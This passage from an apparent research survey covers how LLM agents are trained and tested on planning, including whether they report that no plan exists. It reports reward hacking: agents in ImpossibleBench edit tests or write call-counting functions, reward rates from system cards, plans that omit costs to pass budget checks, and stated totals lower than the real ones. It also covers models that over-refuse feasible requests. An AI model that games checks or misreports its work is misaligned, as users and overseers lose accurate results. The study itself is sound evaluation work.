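Supervised training on finished plans can instead make a model worse at planning. In a comparison in *CARL*, it lowered Qwen3-8B's Blocksworld score from 31.2% to 14.2%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model memorises one solution instead of learning how to plan, because the reference answers contain no reasoning. The two studies used different models and data, but together they suggest that models learn more from example plans that include the checks behind each step.

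Travel planning is harder to break down this way. VAL can reject the first forbidden move, but a budget overrun may not come from any single step. A similar training method for budgets would need steps that record the remaining money and the cheapest way to finish the trip.

### Rewards that a broken plan can earn

An agent in training tries many plans, so it is likely to find any flaw in the reward. If the budget check adds up only the costs the plan lists, a plan can pass by leaving out the taxi fare, and training will make such omissions more common. To prevent this, the check would have to identify the journeys the plan requires and look up their fares itself.

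A lenient judge does the most damage when complete plans are rare, because the earlier formula for accepted drafts also applies to rewarded plans. If 2% of a model's plans are complete, and the judge accepts 95% of these and 10% of the others, only 16% of rewarded plans are complete. Using a strict reward of 0 or 1 doesn't prevent this, because the judge still gives some incomplete plans a 1.

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of wrong rewards by flipping some of them at random during training on Blocksworld. With 10% of rewards flipped, standard reinforcement learning fell from 73.8% to 66.4%, and with 20% it fell to 50.2%. Their method fell from 77.2% to 74.4% with 10% flipped and to 56.4% with 20%.

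Errors of this size are realistic. The judge in *DeepTravel* agreed with human evaluators on 82% of 200 itineraries. After a second look showed that 7% of the human labels were wrong, Ning and colleagues estimated the judge's accuracy at 89%. A judge's mistakes are also more harmful than random ones, which partly cancel out. If a judge always overlooks short connections, every plan that saves time by using one gets an undeserved reward.

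Rules avoid that problem but can miss what the user asked for. On free-form requests, Qu and colleagues found that ranking systems by rules alone had almost no relation to the ranking from their full evaluation, while ranking them by a language model alone came close to it. A rule can confirm that a museum is open, but it can't easily confirm that a trip suits a Harry Potter fan. One solution is to use rules to check feasibility and a judge only to compare the plans that pass, so that the judge's errors can't make a broken plan look complete.

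The second reward in *CARL* has a different weakness. It measures whether the constraints change the output, not whether the output meets them. If "no flights" made the model book more flights, the reward would still be high. The reward also has no upper limit, so a model could keep increasing it by making its outputs stranger. Qi and colleagues prevent this by penalising large departures from the original model and giving the second reward a small weight. At ten times that weight, performance fell far below that of standard training. When they replaced the divergence with a squared difference, training collapsed after about 120 steps and the final score was 0.2%.

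### Better plans or better checking

A model can learn to write better plans without learning to recognise bad ones. To measure whether training taught a model to check plans, researchers would have to show it complete and broken plans before and after training, and count how often it accepts each kind. None of these studies reports that test.

PDDL-Instruct comes closest to training a model to check its plans, because its first phase teaches the model to explain errors and its second makes the model write out what each action changes. But Verma and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the plans and left self-verification to future work. The *Planner-R1* agents had a calculator, but we can't tell from their scores whether they used it to catch overspending or learned to choose cheaper hotels. In a sample of 50 user requests to *DeepTravel*, the share of plans with factual errors fell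 from as much as 50% to under 20%, but the agent could have achieved this by copying search results more accurately, without checking the plan afterward.

The attribution scores in *CARL*, which measure how strongly the constraints influence the output, rose after training. The reward was designed to increase this influence, but constraints can influence a model's output without the model checking that they are met. Qu et al. and Zhao et al. also scored only finished plans. All six studies therefore measured a gain in planning rather than in checking, and a developer who uses one of these models still needs an external checker.

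The evidence is mixed on whether the gains extend beyond the training tasks. The table gives results on benchmarks that the models had not trained on. TripCraft is a travel benchmark with more detailed constraints, τ-bench tests customer service with tools, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks.

| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | TravelPlanner | Natural Plan, trips | 11.3% | 19.5% |
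| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | TravelPlanner | Natural Plan, calendars | 32.2% | 34.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | TravelPlanner | τ-bench, retail | 28.0% | 33.9% |
| Qi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | TravelPlanner | TripCraft | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Qi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Blocksworld | ALFWorld | 21.9% | 21.1% |

The TripCraft result is the most direct warning, because the model had improved by 54 points on TravelPlanner. Some of what it learned carried over to TripCraft, where the share of plans that met every user constraint rose from 14.8% to 25.7%. But only 2.9% of plans met all of TripCraft's commonsense rules, so almost none were complete.

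Longer training can also narrow a model's abilities. After 2,000 training steps on TravelPlanner, the 8B model in *Planner-R1* scored 14.0% on Natural Plan's trip-planning tasks and 23.2% on its calendar-scheduling tasks. After 3,000 steps, these scores had dropped to 10.7% and 20.1%, which were lower than the model's scores before this training.

*TripScore* reports better results on unfamiliar wording. The share of feasible plans on free-form requests doubled, even though the training set contained no such requests. But the feasibility rules were the same, so the test covered new requests but not new constraints. The disguised version of Blocksworld likewise changes only the names. Verma and colleagues describe their test domains and problems as new, but they don't separate results on new problems in familiar domains from results on domains with unfamiliar rules.

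A clearer test would leave one kind of constraint out of training. Researchers could train an agent on opening hours, room types and travel times, then test it on trips with a budget. If it kept to the budget as reliably as an agent trained with budgets, it would have learned to fit constraints together in general.

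## Testing whether agents report that no plan exists

Most of the benchmarks described so far can't show whether an agent recognises an impossible task, because every task in them has a solution. A test of this ability needs impossible tasks, and its main measure is the detection rate, the share of those tasks that the agent correctly reports as infeasible. It also needs feasible tasks, because an agent that always answers "infeasible" would have a perfect detection rate without ever producing a plan.

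### Changing one detail of a solvable task

*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) presents 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, such as hospital appointments, ferry journeys and shopping on a budget. Annotators made 256 of them infeasible by changing one quantity, time window, capacity or rule until no plan worked. In one problem, a student must print her exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00 and then travel to the exam centre. Printing takes 10 minutes and the journey takes 25, so she can arrive no earlier than 8:35. The problem is feasible if the gate closes at 8:45 but not if it closes at 8:30. The annotators favoured narrow conflicts, such as a need for 187 units when only 186 are available.

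The models had no tools. Each prompt contained all the facts and the exact answer to give if no plan existed. The table shows some of the results, from October 2026.

| Model | Infeasible problems detected | Feasible problems called infeasible | Feasible problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92.2% | 2.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking | 90.2% | 2.0% | 76.9% |
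| Qwen3.5-27B, no thinking | 64.1% | 41.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no thinking | 30.9% | 16.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 4.0% | 6.9% |

GPT-6.1 Sol missed one infeasible problem. Its plan cost 61,800 taka, one taka over the budget of 61,799, but the model gave the total as 60,300.

GPT-6.1 Sol made more errors in the other direction, calling six feasible problems infeasible. Such errors matter when most requests are feasible. Suppose an agent has the same error rates and 1% of its requests are infeasible. Out of 10,000 requests, it correctly reports about 100 as infeasible and wrongly reports about 80, so only 56% of its reports of infeasibility are right. If 10% of requests are infeasible, 93% of those reports are right.

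A model's detection rate can also rise because it answers "infeasible" more often, without getting better at telling infeasible problems from feasible ones. When Masud and colleagues translated the problems into English, Qwen3.5-4B's detection rate rose from 30.9% to 62.5%, but the share of feasible problems that it called infeasible also rose, from 16.5% to 48.3%. The gap between the two rates stayed at about 14 points.

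The same tendency weakens the study's conclusion that harder problems reduce planning accuracy much more than detection. Qwen3.5-27B without thinking solved 37.2% of the feasible easy problems and 7.4% of the feasible hard ones, while its detection rate rose from 54% to 67%. It probably answered "infeasible" more often when it had trouble finding a plan. Planning is also scored more strictly than detection. A plan counts only if it exactly matches the single best answer, and four of the six GPT-6.1 Sol plans marked wrong broke no hard constraint.

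Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also made solvable tasks unsolvable through small changes, such as removing the only truck in a package's destination city or lowering a server's capacity below its required load. The instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable, but the four older models tested, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, did so in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). Of the 22 detections by models that planned from a full description, 13 came from one task, in which a robot can never pick up a ball because neither of its grippers is free.

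These models gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440 episodes. They very rarely declared a task unsolvable, but they were right 32 of the 33 times they did.

Adding a critic didn't help. The critic was a second call to the same model that reviewed each action before the agent took it, and the agent and critic together detected none of the unsolvable tasks. The critic had only the information the agent already had and couldn't look anything up, so it had no new evidence that the goal couldn't be reached.

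The experiment's rules may explain some of the misses. For agents that acted step by step, one disallowed action ended the episode, and about nine in ten of their misses ended that way, before the agent could reconsider. But models that planned from a full description could consider the whole task before answering, and they detected only 9.2% of the unsolvable tasks, compared with 8.3% for the step-by-step agents.

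### Removing something the plan needs

TREK, the travel benchmark described earlier, has 267 infeasible trip requests, divided equally among three causes. Some requests name a hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist. Others need a direct flight that nobody operates, such as one from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France. The rest have a budget below the lowest possible cost. An agent gets credit only if it refuses the request and names the correct cause. The scoring program uses the database to work out the cause independently.

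GPT-5.6 reported that no plan existed for 97.0% of the infeasible trips, although it completed fewer than half of the feasible ones. Kimi-K2.5 completed far fewer feasible trips but scored 93.6% on the infeasible ones. Qwen3-Next-80B was the weakest at refusing, with 23.2%.

In TREK, recognising an impossible trip is much easier than planning a possible one, partly because the prompt helps so much. In the prompt, Qi and colleagues list all three causes of impossibility, tell agents to look up hotels and attractions by name before declaring them missing, and explain that a leg with no search results cannot be flown. An agent can therefore identify many of the impossible trips with one search. Detecting a budget that is too low takes more work, but the infeasible budgets are always at least 8% below the lowest possible cost. None of the conflicts is as narrow as the single-taka one that GPT-6.1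 Sol missed.

GPT-5.6 also seems to have refused some trips that were possible. It misjudged feasibility on 4.4% of all 800 requests, or about 35. Eight of these were infeasible, so the other 27 or so were feasible, about 5% of the 533 feasible requests. In a few of those, the agent may have submitted no answer rather than refused the trip.

A task can also be impossible because the agent lacks a tool. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built such tasks automatically with a method called FeasiGen. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks from four existing tests of tool use and kept those that all three completed. If Sⱼ is the set of tools that model j used, the essential tools are

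C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

Taking C away makes the task infeasible unless another tool can do the same job. This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks.

The prompt told each agent to judge first whether its tools were sufficient, and to answer "STOP" if they weren't. GPT-5.5 did best in these tests from May 2026, but it carried on with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, averaged over the four sources. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried on with 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. GPT-5.5 used about 6,000 tokens on a task when it carried on and 1,300 when it stopped.

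Some of these apparent errors were correct decisions, because some labels were wrong. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. In 8 of the other 15, a remaining tool could replace the missing one, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

Cheng and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5 correctly completed 223 of the infeasible tasks, and they suggest that models had memorised the answers. But GPT-5.5 also continued with 223 tasks, and the two counts match for all nine models on all four sources. If both counts were right, every continued run would have succeeded, yet the paper's cost figures treat those runs as failures. The table probably counts all continued runs, whether or not the answer was right. In a manual check of 100 such runs, 91 gave an answer without calling any of the required tools. A travel-planning agent would be doing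 the same if it quoted a fare it had never looked up.

Dividing the work between two models seemed to help a great deal. When Qwen3.5-122B planned and GPT-OSS-120B executed, the pair carried on with 2.6% of the infeasible tasks, compared with 57.8% for the Qwen model alone. But the researchers ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, where a planner that always stopped would have scored a perfect 0%. The improvement could therefore reflect better judgement or just a greater readiness to stop. The study reports no false abstention rate for single agents either.

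### Why detection rates range from 9% to 99.6%

The table compares the best model in three of the tests with the combined result of the four older models.

| Test | Cause of infeasibility | Model | Detected | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaPlan, Masud and colleagues | One changed quantity, time or rule | GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| TREK, Qi and colleagues | Missing place or car type, missing flight, low budget | GPT-5.6 | 97.0%, with the correct cause | About 5% |
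| FeasiGen, Cheng and colleagues | Missing tool | GPT-5.5 | 76.5% | Not reported |
| Formal planning, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | Small change to a solvable problem | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models | 8.9% | 0.07% |

Newer models account for part of the range. The models in the last row are the oldest, and the researchers deliberately excluded reasoning models. In BanglaPlan, Llama 3.1 8B, also an older model, detected 6.2% of the infeasible problems, while GPT-6.1 Sol missed only one.

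The clearest evidence is about the effect of reasoning, because researchers can turn it on and off in the same model. In BanglaPlan, reasoning raised Qwen3.5-27B's detection rate from 64.1% to 90.2% and cut its false abstentions from 41.0% to 2.0%. In FeasiGen, reasoning raised Qwen3.5-122B's detection rate from 27.6% to 42.2% but lowered the larger Qwen3.5-397B's rate from 60.0% to 55.3%. With reasoning on, the larger model sometimes suggested outside services for the user to try when it should have stopped.

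Results also depend on the kind of task. Qwen3.5-27B detected 90.2% of the infeasible problems in BanglaPlan but only 51.1% in FeasiGen. DeepSeek-V3.2 named the correct cause for 91.0% of TREK's infeasible trips, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised 45.4% of FeasiGen's infeasible tasks.

One likely reason is that some conflicts are harder to spot. BanglaPlan states every number in the prompt, whereas in FeasiGen an agent has to foresee that it will need a tool that isn't on its list, which is harder when the need arises late in a task. GPT-5.5 carried on with 13.0% of the infeasible tasks from StableToolBench, a set of tool-use problems, but with 35.5% of those from τ-bench, which uses customer-service conversations with several turns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with 99.1% of the τ-bench tasks.

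No study has isolated this effect by testing a capable model on the same conflict, once hidden and once revealed. The nearest comparison tested the older models both with a full description and when they had to fetch the facts. Both detection rates were so low that a difference would have been hard to see.

All four tests offered an "infeasible" answer, so that option can't explain the differences between them. Experiments with impossible programming tasks have shown that offering it can still have a large effect on a single model.

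### Impossible programming tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written specification or each other. For example, one test may require f(2) to equal 4 while another requires it to equal 5. These two tests form a minimal conflict set. An agent can pass both only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or by writing a function that counts its calls and returns a different answer the second time. The benchmark therefore counts every pass as cheating.

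GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the self-contradictory tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The prompt included an instruction to stop and explain if a test was flawed, but the system kept returning the failed tests and asking for another attempt. When the researchers also let agents end the task by flagging it for human intervention, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

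The prompt's wording also had a large effect. On shorter programming problems, a prompt that told GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests reduced its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%.

AI laboratories run similar tests as part of their research on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the task's designer did not intend. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, includes reward hacking in the alignment assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of hacking on impossible tasks:

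| Task and prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming, warning against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer screen, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer screen, warning against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less often in all four conditions, and the warning reduced its hacking on both kinds of task. On screen tasks, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the warning than without it, so developers can't assume that a warning will work for every model.

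These tests give evidence about honesty that a detection rate doesn't. A false plan may come from an arithmetic slip, but an agent that edits a test to make it pass is working around a requirement, much like one that omits a taxi fare to stay within budget. However, a hacking rate has the same weakness as a detection rate, because an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score of 0%. Contradictory unit tests also differ from bookings that fit in pairs but not all together, so a low hacking rate doesn't show that an agent would notice an impossible trip.

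### Scoring requests in pairs

A sound test would pair every infeasible request with a nearly identical feasible one. Suppose a traveller needs only a train, a hotel room and a concert ticket, and the cheapest combination costs $470. The developer writes two requests that differ only in the budget, which is $470 in the feasible request and $469 in the infeasible one.

The labels should come from a solver working on a closed database. For each pair, the solver finds a plan for one twin and proves that the other has none. If it times out, the developer discards the pair. People should then solve the written requests without seeing the labels, as BanglaPlan's validators did, to catch any mismatch between the wording and the formal version. If 5% of the tasks labeled infeasible are feasible, a perfect agent will appear to miss 5% of them, which would hide the difference between a miss rate of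 0.1% and one of 1%.

An agent earns a point only if it gives a valid plan for the feasible twin and reports that the other is infeasible. An agent that always answers "infeasible" or always returns a plan therefore earns nothing. One that answers "infeasible" at random with probability q can score at most q(1 − q), which never exceeds 25%, even if all its plans are valid.

BanglaPlan doesn't score pairs, but its results suggest how much pair scoring would change an agent's score. If v is the share of feasible twins that an agent solves and d is the share of infeasible twins that it detects, its paired score must lie between max(0, v + d − 1) and min(v, d). The next table assumes that v and d would be the same on a paired test as on BanglaPlan.

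| Model | Overall accuracy in BanglaPlan | Possible paired score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.7% | 98.0% to 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85.1% | 74.9% to 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking | 80.3% | 67.1% to 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no thinking | 30.9% | 0% to 19.5% |
| Always "infeasible" | 25.6% | 0% |

Seven of the eleven model configurations in BanglaPlan scored below the constant answer "infeasible". With paired scoring, none of them could.

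The paired score depends on both planning ability and judgement about whether a plan exists, so an agent that correctly tries to solve the feasible twin but returns a broken plan loses the point. The developer should therefore also publish the detection rate, the false abstention rate and the share of broken plans.

The agent should see the twins in separate conversations, or it could infer the answer by comparing them. The gap should also vary between pairs. A budget might fall short by $1, by 1% or by 10%, which could show how small a conflict the agent can detect. TREK has many feasible budgets that are only 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest plan, but no infeasible budgets that are equally close. In other pairs, the developer should change a deadline, a room's capacity or a rule, so that a low budget isn't the only sign that no plan exists.

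### Checking the reason and the totals

An agent can reject an impossible request for the wrong reason. If the concert trip costs at least $470 and the budget is $450, an agent might correctly call the trip infeasible, but only because it misread the train timetable. The traveller would then look for another train and still be $20 short.

To catch this, the test should require the agent to name the conflicting requirements and propose a change. Here the conflict consists of the budget, the train, the room and the concert. A program can check the answer in three steps:

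1. It gives the solver only the named requirements and confirms that they have no joint solution.
2. It removes each named requirement in turn and confirms that the others can be met. Otherwise an agent could pass the first step by listing everything in the request.
3. It applies the proposed change to the full request and confirms that a plan now exists.

A proposal to raise the budget to $460 would fail the third step, but a proposal to raise it to $470 or drop the concert would pass. If a request contains several conflicts, as with four meetings in two hours, the agent may have to propose several changes to pass.

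TREK uses a simpler form of this check, requiring agents to name the cause. An agent that refused every trip and always named the budget as the cause would still get a third of the infeasible trips right. Guessing a whole conflict set and a change that works is much harder.

When an agent does return a plan, the program should recompute the total from the database and compare it with the total the agent stated.

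| Agent's stated total | Recomputed total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within budget | Within budget | The plan passes the budget check |
| Over budget | Over budget | The agent openly returned a plan that costs too much |
| Within budget | Over budget | The user can't see the overspending from the agent's answer |
| Over budget | Within budget | An arithmetic error could make the agent reject a good plan |

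GPT-6.1 Sol's false plan belongs in the third row. It is worse for a user than a plan that openly goes over budget, because the stated total gives the user no reason to check it.

The comparison doesn't show whether an agent misled the user deliberately. Honest mistakes would also make the stated totals in false plans too low on average, because an agent that overestimates a plan's cost usually won't submit it. Tool logs can provide better evidence. If a calculator returned 61,800 and the agent then reported 60,300, the agent had the correct total and didn't use it.

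### With and without an "infeasible" answer

Every pair should run under two prompts. One lets the agent return a plan or report that none exists. The other only asks for a plan, as most users would. Neither should list the likely reasons that no plan exists, because that would tell the agent where to look.

If an agent detects 95% of infeasible requests with the option and 50% without it, it can evidently recognise many conflicts that it doesn't mention unless invited to. A developer may be able to fix this by changing the prompt or adding a button. If the agent detects only 10% under both prompts, the developer will probably need a better model or an external checker. Testers also need to run the feasible twins under both prompts, because the option may increase false abstentions. When Zhong and colleagues added their flag, performance on the ordinary programming tasks fell slightly.

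Without a fixed answer format, some replies will fall between a plan and a refusal. An agent may return a trip for $470 and add that this is slightly more than the traveller wanted to spend. This is more useful than hiding the overspend, but the traveller still doesn't learn that no cheaper trip exists. The test should count such replies separately.

### How many tasks a test needs

A perfect score doesn't prove that an agent never misses an infeasible request. If it misses each one with probability m, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n independent tasks is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

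m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Infeasible tasks, no misses | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that misses none of 300 tasks probably has a miss rate below about 1%. GPT-6.1 Sol missed one of 256 problems, so its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 infeasible requests a year would return about 180 false plans.

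The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but BanglaPlan has ten examples of each of 100 problem types, and a model that misunderstands one type may fail on several of its examples. Repeating a task also doesn't add independent evidence about other tasks. The 360 unsolvable episodes that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran came from only ten different tasks, so even a perfect result would have been weak evidence about other tasks.

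## Training models to say that no plan exists

A model trained only on tasks that have solutions may stop saying that a task is impossible, as researchers have seen in mathematics. If many training tasks are infeasible and the model rarely solves the others, it may learn to call almost every task infeasible, which researchers have seen in planning.

### Reinforcement learning that removed refusals

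Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers. They then gave the models unanswerable problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The training could cut a model's refusals by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

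To reverse this, the researchers had o3-mini rewrite some training problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. The reward was one point for a correct answer or a justified refusal, and zero otherwise. The table compares training on only answerable problems with training on a mix in which 10% were unanswerable. AMC23 is a set of 40 answerable competition problems.

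| Model | Refusals, answerable only | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | AMC23, answerable only | AMC23, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

The smallest model barely changed when unanswerable problems made up 10% of its training, but at 30% it refused about 90% of such problems. Accuracy on the other answerable tests usually fell by no more than five points.

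Song and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions after training only on mathematics. But they didn't test it on answerable factual questions, so it may refuse most questions outside mathematics. Many of their problems are also unanswerable because information is missing, whereas an infeasible request has requirements that clash. If a traveller forgets to state a budget, there are usually many possible trips, and the agent should ask for the budget instead of reporting that no trip exists.

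### Fine-tuning that taught one answer

Masud and colleagues got the opposite result when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 834 BanglaPlan problems, using supervised training on the correct answers without any reasoning. They tested the model on the other 166 problems, 42 of which were infeasible.

The share of infeasible problems the model detected rose from zero to 95.2%, but it called 90.9% of all problems infeasible, including 89.5% of the feasible ones. It solved only one more feasible problem than before, raising that share from 3.2% to 4.0%. Its overall accuracy rose from 2.4% to 27.1%, but always answering "infeasible" would have scored 25.3%.

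The researchers suggest that the model learned this answer because all infeasible problems share it, while each feasible problem needs a different, longer plan. That doesn't fully explain why the model preferred an answer that is right only a quarter of the time. The way the training program averages errors could be part of the reason. Every BanglaPlan answer first states whether the problem is feasible, as "true" or "false", and gives a plan only if it is. Suppose the program averages the error over the tokens in each answer, and "false" is a tenth of a short answer while "true" is a hundredth of a long one. With a quarter of the problems infeasible, "false" then has over three times the total weight of "true", so a model that can't tell feasible problems from infeasible ones learns to say "false". This explanation is untested, and Masud and colleagues caution that they tried only one small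 model and one training recipe.

### What the reward favours

Reinforcement learning can lead to the same behaviour for a different reason. Let q be the share of training tasks that are infeasible and s the model's chance of producing a correct plan for a feasible one. Suppose the reward is one point for a correct plan or a correct report of infeasibility, with no penalties. A model that always plans earns (1 − q)s per task on average, and one that always answers "infeasible" earns q. The second earns more if

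q > s / (1 + s)

If a quarter of the tasks are infeasible (q = 0.25) and the model solves 4% of the feasible ones (s = 0.04), always planning earns an average reward of 0.03, while always answering "infeasible" earns 0.25. The model would have to solve more than a third of the feasible tasks before planning earned more. At q = 0.1, always answering "infeasible" earns more only if the model solves less than 11% of the feasible tasks. In ordinary training on solvable problems, q = 0 and answering "infeasible" never earns a reward.

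A model can also vary its answer from task to task. Let p be the probability that a particular request is infeasible, given what the model has worked out about it. The same comparison applies with p in place of q. If s = 0.04, answering "infeasible" earns more reward on average whenever p is above 3.8%, even when a plan is 96% likely to exist.

Penalties move this threshold. If a false plan costs a points and a false abstention costs b, the expected rewards are

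planning: (1 − p)s − pa

"infeasible": p − (1 − p)b

and "infeasible" earns more if

p > (s + b) / (1 + a + s + b)

| Cost of a false plan, a | Cost of a false abstention, b | Threshold if s = 4% | Threshold if s = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4% | 44% |
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 29% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 35% | 57% |
| 0 | 1 | 51% | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 34% | 47% |

Penalising false plans makes a model more likely to say "infeasible", and penalising false abstentions makes it less likely to. A developer might also deduct a point for every broken plan, even when the request is feasible. With s = 0.04 and no penalty for false abstentions, attempting a request that is certainly feasible then scores −0.92 on average. Calling it infeasible scores zero, so the reward favours the false answer.

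Penalties change how much evidence a model needs before it says "infeasible", but they don't provide that evidence. The model still has to learn to tell feasible requests from infeasible ones.

### A penalty needs infeasible tasks

In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the same threshold for a reward with a = 0 and b = 0.5. They tested this reward on mazes, graph and number puzzles, and competition mathematics. Programs checked whether each puzzle had a solution. To make a maze unsolvable, for example, the generator blocked a junction that every route passed through, then ran a search to confirm that no route remained.

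The table shows the results after 120 training steps.

| Training tasks and penalty | Qwen3-4B: solved | Qwen3-4B: detected | Qwen3-1.7B: solved | Qwen3-1.7B: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.4% | 38.8% | 23.0% | 41.7% |
| Solvable only, no penalty | 57.7% | 62.6% | 22.2% | 68.8% |
| Solvable only, with penalty | 65.2% | 44.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Both kinds, no penalty | 60.6% | 84.8% | 21.6% | 85.0% |
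| Both kinds, with penalty | 62.6% | 81.5% | 24.2% | 74.2% |

When all the training tasks were solvable, the penalty reduced the smaller model's detection rate from 68.8% to 4.2%. We would expect this from a training method that compares attempts in groups. If every attempt at a hard puzzle fails, answering "unsolvable" scores the same as a wrong answer when there is no penalty, but lower when there is one. Training with the penalty therefore makes the model answer "unsolvable" less often, and there are no unsolvable puzzles on which that answer could earn a reward.

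With both kinds of task, the penalty reduced detection somewhat and slightly increased the share of problems solved. In shorter runs with the larger model, raising b from 0.5 to 2 lowered detection from 75.8% to 69.4% and raised the share of solved problems by less than a percentage point. Without a penalty, Peng and colleagues' models didn't end up rejecting every problem, although the researchers argue that a penalty is essential to prevent this. The 4B model solved 60.6% of the solvable problems without one, probably because it could already distinguish many of them from the unsolvable ones.

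Training on solvable tasks alone also raised detection of infeasible tasks in both Qwen models, unlike in the mathematics experiments, so it doesn't always remove refusals. In a Llama model, however, it lowered detection from 34.6% to 4.1%.

After 320 training steps with both kinds of task and the penalty, the 4B model solved 69.4% of the solvable problems and detected 87.5% of the unsolvable ones. On the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle it hadn't trained on, it detected only 15.8% of the unsolvable puzzles, up from zero. These puzzles are closer to planning than mathematics questions are, but the prompts stated all the rules, and the agent never had to look anything up.

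### Separating "no plan exists" from "I found no plan"

A model that can't solve a hard timetable needs a truthful way to give up. If it can only give a plan or answer "infeasible", the reward may train it to answer "infeasible" even when a plan exists. Allowing a third answer, "I found no plan", avoids this.

Peng and colleagues included such an answer, "beyond my capabilities", with the reward

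λ(τ − β)

Here β is the share of the model's current attempts at the task that are correct, τ is a target accuracy, and λ sets the size of the reward. Giving up earns points when the model usually fails and loses points when it usually succeeds. The researchers raised τ during training, but this made little overall difference. With τ fixed, the 4B model solved 66.1% and detected 90.6%, and the average of the two rates was almost the same as when τ rose.

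*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a simpler rule for reasoning models, a fixed reward r for abstaining. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of answering correctly is below r. A developer can therefore make the model more cautious by raising r.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains question-answering search agents with a reward for refusing that increases with the question's difficulty. It measures difficulty by how often an earlier version of the model answers the question correctly, and it penalizes the model for refusing too often across a batch. In planning, this reward would suit training a model to say "I found no plan" but not "no plan exists", because it rewards refusal as much on a hard but feasible request as on an impossible one.

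### Solver labels and near-identical twins

A solver can label training tasks as reliably as test tasks, but labels from a language model are less reliable. When two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten mathematics problems, they judged about 87% to be correct modifications. Training on a mislabelled problem rewards the model for refusing a question that has an answer.

*Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used solver labels to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on two problems. The first, minor embedding, means fitting a network of variables onto the fixed wiring of a quantum computer. The second, three-colouring, is the graph-colouring task described earlier, with only three colours. The model trained on 10,000 examples of each problem, about half of them infeasible, and learned to either give a solution or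 state that none exists. The table shows results for a single answer per task.

| Problem and model | Feasible tasks recognised | Infeasible tasks recognised | Feasible tasks with a valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, fine-tuned Llama | 98.0% | 99.0% | 11.2% |
| Embedding, GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 55.0% | 100% | 31.2% |
| Colouring, fine-tuned Llama | 83.8% | 82.3% | 2.3% |
| Colouring, GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.3% | 100% | 24.3% |

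The fine-tuned model learned to judge feasibility without learning to find solutions. GPT-5.2 found more valid solutions but often called feasible tasks infeasible. By contrast, the older planning agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested almost never gave up on a solvable task. Whether a developer should train a model to call tasks infeasible more or less often therefore depends on the model.

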